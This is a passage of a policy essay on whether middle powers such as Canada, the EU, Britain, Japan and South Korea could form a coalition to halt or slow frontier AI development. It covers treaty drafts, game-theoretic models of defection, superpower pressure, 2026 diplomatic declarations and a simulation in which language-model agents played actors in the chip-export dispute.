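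They expect the halt to last until researchers have a record of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, which could take decades. They accept that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give governments powers they could abuse. They think the present course is worse, even on the risk of abuse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would have almost unlimited power.

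The two drafts are complementary. Scher and colleagues explain what a superpower would have to stop and how others would know it had stopped, but they admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was willing when they wrote. The middle-power agreement offers a way to change their minds. It still needs superpower consent, since foreign inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia against its government's will. The middle powers would therefore have to use economic pressure to get both governments to admit inspectors.

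They would also have to agree on who makes decisions under the treaty. MIRI's draft lets the council admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", but the first two members would choose when. Governments that had endured an embargo to get the superpowers into a treaty would want seats from the beginning. The coalition would have to accept the rules itself, so it could not demand a limit of 10²⁴ operations while building the $500 billion laboratory described earlier.

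Some plans would slow development rather than halt it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay proposing that the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown", so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Several companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly. A superpower could accept this more easily than a halt because it would keep its industry. But inspectors would have to judge whether a developer was going too fast, which is harder than checking for training runs that are banned outright.

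### How worried would a government have to be?

A government would accept the losses from an embargo only if it took the danger very seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. They think even a 10 percent chance should make governments act.

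How high the risk must be to justify joining also depends on the coalition's chance of success. Suppose that joining would cost a country half a year's output in lost trade and retaliation, and that avoiding the disaster is worth 50 years' output to it. If the coalition has a one-in-five chance of preventing the disaster, joining is worthwhile if the government puts the risk above 5 percent, because 0.05 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.5. If the coalition has only a one-in-twenty chance, the risk has to be above 20 percent. A finance minister who doubts that sanctions would work could therefore oppose joining without disputing the extinction risk.

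The calculation also assumes that the coalition's chance of success depends entirely on one country's decision. This is most nearly true for a country like India, whose signature could bring the agreement into force. Latvia or New Zealand could stay out, leave the burden to others, and get the same protection.

In an online reply to critics, one author agreed that the plan depends on deep conviction and that weaker motives would be easy to break. But the author counts the fear of permanent rule by a single American or Chinese power as a deep enough conviction. Leaders who think that even the best outcome of the race would dismantle their state have little reason to accept a trade deal to stay out of the coalition. Including this fear widens the possible membership considerably, because a government can fear domination without believing that AI will kill anyone. The same fear also leads some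 governments towards other policies, such as building their own AI or bargaining for access.

### Self-defence against a training run

The claimed right of self-defence goes well beyond established law. The UN Charter preserves the right to use force "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, usually under a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster formulated in the 1840s. The test requires an immediate and overwhelming need that leaves no other choice. A company training a model is not attacking anyone. The harm might come months later or not at all, and the company's government would deny wanting it.

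The members of a coalition could agree to treat such training as an attack, but they could not bind countries outside the agreement, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. In the nearest precedent, Israel called its 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor self-defence, and every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn it. The law changes when enough states behave differently, and a reactor that might one day supply a bomb is arguably less dangerous than a system its makers cannot control. But the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a coalition could not count on the Council's approval.

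War is the greater problem. MIRI's draft also allows members to disrupt a rogue project if sanctions fail, but under that draft the United States and China would usually be acting against a weaker state. In the middle-power version, they are the likely targets. Most of the coalition's members could not attack an American data centre, and many rely on American forces for their defence.

Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons. In their earlier paper, the authors judged nuclear threats a very shaky deterrent, because a red line for AI research would be hazy and a nuclear threat offers no small first step. The new agreement's ladder of penalties partly corrects this, since a government can tighten export controls, wait and tighten them again. At the top of the ladder, though, a superpower would still have to believe that Britain or India would risk its own destruction over a training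 run whose danger experts still disputed.

Defenders can point out that the race may cause a war anyway. An agreement with clear stages could give both sides more warning. This argument supports the early penalties better than it supports a right to strike, which would give a superpower a reason to attack first or hide its research.

### If victory seems near

The paper itself warns that sanctions may fail if they come too late. A superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. In the game above, a penalty of 3 is enough when racing alone is worth 5 points. If racing alone is worth 50, the penalty has to exceed 47, and no trade embargo can grow that fast.

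A critic raised the same objection with the authors online, suggesting that leaders would behave this way if they thought superintelligence was two to five years off. One author replied that this is why the agreement includes self-defence, and would be surprised if governments organised quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. In the worse cases, economic measures might slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a serious military deterrent. The critic also asked how members would resist American offers and threats made to each of them separately. The author conceded that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving.

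Some embargoes could plausibly gain time, as the reply claims. By the earlier estimates, withholding all Korean memory for two years would gain about 16 months, and withholding new lithography machines would gain at most four. But a coalition that used the 16 months to prepare an attack would be heading for the war it was founded to prevent. Inspections and talks would be a better use of the time, though both require a superpower that is willing to negotiate.

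The proposal is strongest early on, when few people see a need for it. The penalties could then be small, a superpower would lose little by agreeing to limits, and its chips would still come from coalition members. But governments would have to act on a forecast. If they waited for better evidence, they would have less power over the outcome.

### Canada and the coalition for safety rules

Most talk of a coalition in 2026 has been about safety standards. A few days after the June cut-off, officials and advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies separate from Washington and Beijing. One advocate had heard from worried staff at American laboratories who wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate".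 But a policy adviser thought that nothing would happen if Mark Carney called for a pause on his own, and that Canada needed a coalition before it could demand one.

Carney's own position was less clear. At the G7 summit that week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the country could lead one. By September he was suggesting a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. No government had launched the board at that point. A board that can only make recommendations works best when its most powerful members want it to work, and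 the United States is central to both finance and AI.

### What governments did when the laboratories asked to slow down

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in frontier AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The council's analyst Connor Martin doubted that a slowdown would follow, because the companies' incentives still conflict. Competitors in that position sometimes welcome a rule that binds all of them, and middle powers could have used this unusual opening to propose one.

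Norway and Finland moved quickly. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, contacted Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability levels.

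The statement does not ask anyone to slow down. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and does not define the capability levels that would trigger a meeting. The founding group, with roughly 15 percent of world output and 6 percent of world population, would also have been too small for the 2025 agreement. It did not include India, Japan, South Korea, Britain or France.

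The next day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that when Solomon was asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

Campaigners wanted more. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself, and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* objects that the Security Council discussed AI that week without considering the Norwegian and Finnish proposal, and points out that governments founded the International Energy Agency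 soon after the oil shock of the 1970s. The United States led that effort, however, which makes the comparison less helpful.

France gathered a partly different group on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, including Japan and Britain, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also want common evaluation methods, quick warnings about serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. An earlier copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists only six states and, unlike the Dutch version, does not include verification among the urgent results.

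The shutdown promise matters for any future pause, although each company would still decide when to use it. The American treasury secretary attended but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Even if every state that signed in Paris joined the 20 countries from September, they would have about a quarter of the world's output but only 9 percent of its population.

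Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose adding a penalty without an embargo. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. These countries would also agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The market-access rule resembles the import limits in the 2025 agreement, and a government could adopt it without threatening anyone's chip supply. But a test before release comes too late if the danger arises while a developer is using an unreleased model to build the next one. The rule could cover that case only if companies also had to report on their internal models, which the Paris signatories have accepted at most in principle.

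## Would a coalition hold under pressure?

An embargo, a joint laboratory and a shared market-access rule would all fail if enough members accepted a better offer from Washington or Beijing. A loosely organised coalition would probably lose Britain, Japan or South Korea early, because these countries rely heavily on American protection. It would hold better if its members ensured, before the pressure started, that any country that left would lose a lot. No group of middle powers had publicly done that for AI by December 2026.

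### When does it pay to leave?

A member gains more by staying than by leaving if

p × V − R ≥ D − S

Here p is the coalition's chance of success, V is what success would be worth to the member, and R is the harm the member suffers from retaliation while it stays. D is the value of the separate deal a superpower offers it for leaving, and S is what it would forfeit by leaving, such as money already paid in.

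Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, R is 20, D is 30 and S is 0 for every member. These numbers are not estimates for any real country. Staying is at least as good as leaving if p is at least 0.5, because 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. If the coalition's chance of success is 0.6, staying is worth 40 and everyone stays.

Washington then raises its offer to one member from 30 to 45. That member would now need a 0.65 chance of success to stay, which the coalition doesn't have, so it leaves. If its departure lowers the chance to 0.45, staying is worth only 25 to each of the others, so they accept their own deals worth 30 and the coalition ends.

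A forfeit would have prevented this. If S were 20 for everyone, most members would need a chance of only 0.3 to stay, and the one with the better offer would need 0.45. With a chance of 0.6, they would all stay.

The other members could also outbid Washington. The tempted member gains only 5 units by leaving, while each of the others loses 10 if the coalition breaks up, so any one of them could pay it enough to stay. But Washington could raise its offer again, and the members would have to agree on who pays while each hoped that another would do it.

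In this model, 15 more units of threatened retaliation give a member as much reason to leave as a deal worth 15 more. Threats are less of a burden for Washington, which has to deliver on an offer but never has to carry out a threat that works. Members' decisions also depend on what they expect other members to do. If ministers in Ottawa believe that Japan is about to leave, they will base their decision on the lower chance of 0.45 and may leave first.

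The formula assumes that a country that leaves gets nothing from the coalition's later success. That is reasonable for a laboratory or an access guarantee, because members can exclude outsiders. It is wrong for a coalition that stops a race to superintelligence, because stopping the race would make everyone safer, including countries that left. A country that left would still have a 0.45 chance of gaining 100, plus 30 from its deal. Leaving would therefore be worth 75, compared with 40 for staying, so members would need a forfeit of at least 35 to keep the country in.

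### What could Washington and Beijing threaten?

Japan and South Korea are especially exposed to horizontal escalation, because Washington could respond to a dispute over AI by casting doubt on its commitment to defend them. The United States has promised to defend both countries, and for years has kept about 50,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea. Neither country has nuclear weapons, but China and North Korea do. An American president could frighten both governments without withdrawing any troops, just by saying publicly that he was reconsidering these commitments.

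Carrying out the threat would hurt the United States too. Its bases in Japan would be vital in a war over Taiwan, and a South Korea without American protection might build its own nuclear weapons. Leaders in Tokyo and Seoul may therefore doubt that Washington would go that far, but if they are wrong, they could lose much more than their AI supply.

Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the Second World War, and British submarines carry American-made nuclear missiles. Washington can stop sharing intelligence very quickly. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week after a public quarrel between the two presidents, and resumed once Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Britain is not fighting for survival and gives the Americans valuable intelligence in return, so it could probably hold out longer than Ukraine did.

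In the 1980s New Zealand banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, and it kept the ban even after the United States suspended its promise to defend the country and cut back intelligence sharing. However, New Zealand had no hostile neighbour, which made American protection easier to give up.

Britain has tied itself more closely to the United States in military AI. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, announced a partnership with Washington on AI and autonomous systems on 22 September 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The article also describes worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch".

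Britain's close relationship with the United States has not spared it from American pressure. ECFR says that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that a technology deal promising £150 billion of investment in Britain was reportedly on hold by July. The United States could offer a similar deal to draw Britain out of a coalition, but because the earlier deal stalled, the British government should value a new offer at less than the amount promised.

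Tariffs are a more familiar form of pressure. On 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed making Canada the EU's first "associate member". The next day, hours before Carney spoke to the European Parliament in Strasbourg, Trump threatened the EU with "very serious" tariffs if it went ahead, according to Africanews' *Carney appelle à une alliance renforcée avec l’UE* (2026). The partnership would not have threatened anyone's chip supply, so a coalition that withheld memory or EUV machines could expect a harsher response.

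European governments stood together in January 2026, when Trump announced tariffs on eight countries, including Denmark, Germany, France and Britain, that opposed his demand for Greenland. The eight issued a joint reply, the EU discussed retaliation, and Trump dropped the tariffs within days. Falling share prices may have influenced him as much as European unity did. Governments would also find it harder to rally voters behind access to an AI model than behind an ally's territory.

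Pressure can even make a country more willing to join. A month before his visit to Europe, Carney suspended trade talks with Washington because, he said, it offered too little and asked too much. The Insider's *Выбор Канады остановить переговоры с США был правильным* reports that he responded to new American tariffs by adding $7.5 billion to an earlier $25 billion of support for workers and companies. In the model's terms, Canada had been offered a poor separate deal and was already suffering some of the retaliation it might otherwise have feared.

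Independence had probably become more valuable to Canadians as well. Aiello (2026) reports in *Why PM Carney’s trip to Europe this week* that Trump was still musing about making all of North America American territory. But Canada still sells most of its exports to the United States, so Washington could do much more damage.

China can also put pressure on members, particularly if a coalition restricts Chinese AI developers as well as American ones. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China discouraged group tours and closed many stores owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the site. The number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017. South Korea kept the system but said it had no plans to add more.

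After Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China imposed heavy tariffs on its barley and wine. Australia found other buyers for much of its barley and did not back down, and China lifted the tariffs in 2023 and 2024. Australia's experience suggests that a rich country can withstand Chinese trade pressure for several years. It does not show that a country could withstand Chinese and American pressure together, which a coalition to halt the AI race would have to expect.

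### Who would join?

In June 2026 Leicht forecast which countries would join the $500 billion laboratory he had described. He thought the EU, Canada and Australia would probably join at short notice, but Britain, Japan and South Korea were unlikely to join reliably because of their ties with Washington and need for security guarantees. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand might cooperate more loosely. He gave no probabilities and based the forecast on his own understanding of these relationships.

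| Possible member | What it would bring | Main pressure on it | Leicht's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Money, industry, EUV machines | Tariffs, loss of American help against Russia | Likely |
| Canada | Researchers, sites for data centres | Tariffs | Likely |
| Australia | Sites for data centres | Loss of submarines and intelligence, Chinese tariffs | Likely |
| Britain | Researchers, a capable government | Loss of intelligence and missile support | Unlikely to join reliably |
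| Japan | Money, chip materials | Doubts about American defence, Chinese trade pressure | Unlikely to join reliably |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Doubts about American defence, Chinese trade pressure | Unlikely to join reliably |

If Leicht is right, the coalition would have to rely on EUV machines and German parts rather than memory or chip materials. The Dutch would at least have more support than they had when they gave in to pressure over ASML's sales to China.

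Australia looks like the least certain of the three likely members. It is counting on the United States for nuclear-powered submarines, shares intelligence with it, and was a founding member of Pax Silica. Its government might prefer hosting American data centres to hosting a rival laboratory's.

Leicht expects Washington to approach members one at a time. It might, for instance, offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain could be relied on to refuse. He therefore prefers a small, committed group to a larger one that later loses members. A country that leaves halfway can do more damage than one that never joins, because others may have built plans around its money or computers.

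Leicht suggests that hesitant countries could join the coalition later, at a higher price, if American policy became more threatening. States outside the close alliance could pay for guaranteed access one level below members', without full voting rights.

His main remedy is to increase what a country loses by leaving. Members would commit most of their money, researchers and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left. If a country had already paid $40 billion of a $50 billion share into a common fund, leaving would save it only $10 billion. The protection would be weakest in the first months, before members had paid in much money. It would also work poorly for researchers, who can resign whatever their government has promised.

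Members could reduce the harm from retaliation by sharing it. Since 2023, EU law has allowed the bloc to answer economic coercion of one member state with joint trade restrictions. A wider coalition could add a compensation fund for companies that lose sales. Neither measure would replace American troops in South Korea, so both suit countries that mainly fear tariffs.

A member may also leave without any foreign offer. Leicht expects voters to turn against AI as it affects jobs and as people misuse it, and thinks some governments will then regret paying for a laboratory that builds more of it. An election could bring in a government that never supported the coalition.

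### AI agents and the chip dispute

One simulation offers a little evidence about which partners countries choose, but none about whether they stay with them. In *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), language models played 13 actors affected by the American chip export controls of October 2022. The actors included the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories from both countries, the Chinese public, TSMC, Taiwan, India and the EU. A single actor represented the Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers.

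Each agent received information from its actor's public record, along with its aims, the limits it would not cross and some assumptions from published AI scenarios. The researchers ran the exercise with two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

The agents first debated the controls for ten rounds and rarely changed position. DeepSeek's agents did so once in 370 opportunities, and Qwen's 13 times in 390. The toolmakers, TSMC, the EU and India favoured adjusting the controls to allow more sales, as did chipmakers and laboratories on both sides.

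In a second exercise, the agents could act together. Each named the move it would make alone, then proposed joint projects to particular partners, who could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor.

The swing states joined the Western side, whose projects included an Arizona chip plant closed to China and a packaging line shared by the United States and Taiwan. Chinese actors set up their own chip funds and a shared programme of open models. The EU and India had agreed with Chinese companies about loosening the controls, but they sided with the West on joint projects.

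The split in the simulation fits the view that middle powers align with Washington, but simulated states are weak evidence for how real ones would behave. The split also depended heavily on the instructions. When Le and colleagues required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions spanned the US–China divide. They call the contrast "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding".

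The models' training data probably also covered the real dispute, since it extends to about 2024, after the Netherlands and Japan had adopted their own controls. An agent that joined the Western side may have been repeating history rather than weighing its interests.

Le and colleagues scored predictions such as which actors a policy would help or harm, but not whether the coalitions in this case were realistic. On the scored predictions, separate agents got 0.65 and a single model that considered all the actors at once got 0.77, where 1 is perfect. In another case, the agents for Nvidia and Microsoft agreed on a joint project, whereas in reality six companies had made parallel commitments to a government programme.

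The design also left out the pressures that matter most here. The procedure had no stage in which a superpower offered a committed member a better deal, or in which the swing states were asked to form a group against American wishes. It treated Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers as one actor, although a real supplier coalition would have to negotiate that unity. Le and colleagues acknowledge that public records capture private negotiations poorly, and a government that planned to defect would probably begin in private.

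### What governments agreed in 2026

Coordination among middle powers grew quickly in 2026, but governments tried to avoid provoking Washington. In April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she added that nobody should see this as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

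Carney was also careful in Strasbourg in September. He supported studying associate membership of the EU and called for closer cooperation on AI, critical minerals and defence, but said he was not proposing a third bloc to rival the great powers. He was also due to meet Burnham for the first time, in Liverpool, to discuss AI among other topics, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Mark Carney vine la Strasbourg pentru a se adresa Parlamentului European* (2026). Carney's reassurance may reduce the risk of retaliation, but it also makes it harder for a partnership to threaten an embargo.

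The call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September is a rough test of Leicht's forecast. The leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany signed, while those of Britain, Japan and South Korea did not. The leaders of France, Italy and Poland did not sign either, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), so it may be a mistake to count the EU as one likely member.

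Signing also required little of the signatories. InfoCom reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, and that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes the United States and China will join. Australia and Singapore signed without giving up their places in Pax Silica. Britain and Japan did not sign in September but endorsed the Paris declaration on AI safety seven weeks later, so fear of Washington may not explain why they stayed out.

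In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to take the lead. It described the September statement as only a call to action, but a possible sign that middle powers were building the tools and networks they need to coordinate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had just called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern technology in a speech at the institute. Such a coalition might be narrower than the September group, which included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as democracies.

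In November, Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty that addressed their reliance on a few technology providers. Norway said frontier AI safety would be its main priority when it chairs the countries' digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

On 12 November Britain and Norway promised to "explore" joint work on computing infrastructure, military AI, safety testing and international rules. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* sets no budgets or deadlines for this work. It could still lead to something useful, because Norway has clean energy for data centres and Britain has experienced AI testers. But neither country promised to help the other if a superpower retaliated.

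Burnham takes over the G20 presidency for Britain from Trump in Miami later in December 2026. He wants to use it to get rich countries to agree on common AI standards in a "compact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report, quotes a senior figure who compares the approach to the "coalition of the willing" that supports Ukraine. That coalition has spent almost two years planning post-war security arrangements that are not yet in place.

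Few people know what form the compact would take, and Burnham probably won't make a substantive move in Miami. He plans to start with private talks because he needs both American and Chinese approval. Requiring their approval could produce standards that the superpowers follow, but it also lets either of them block the compact without buying off any member.
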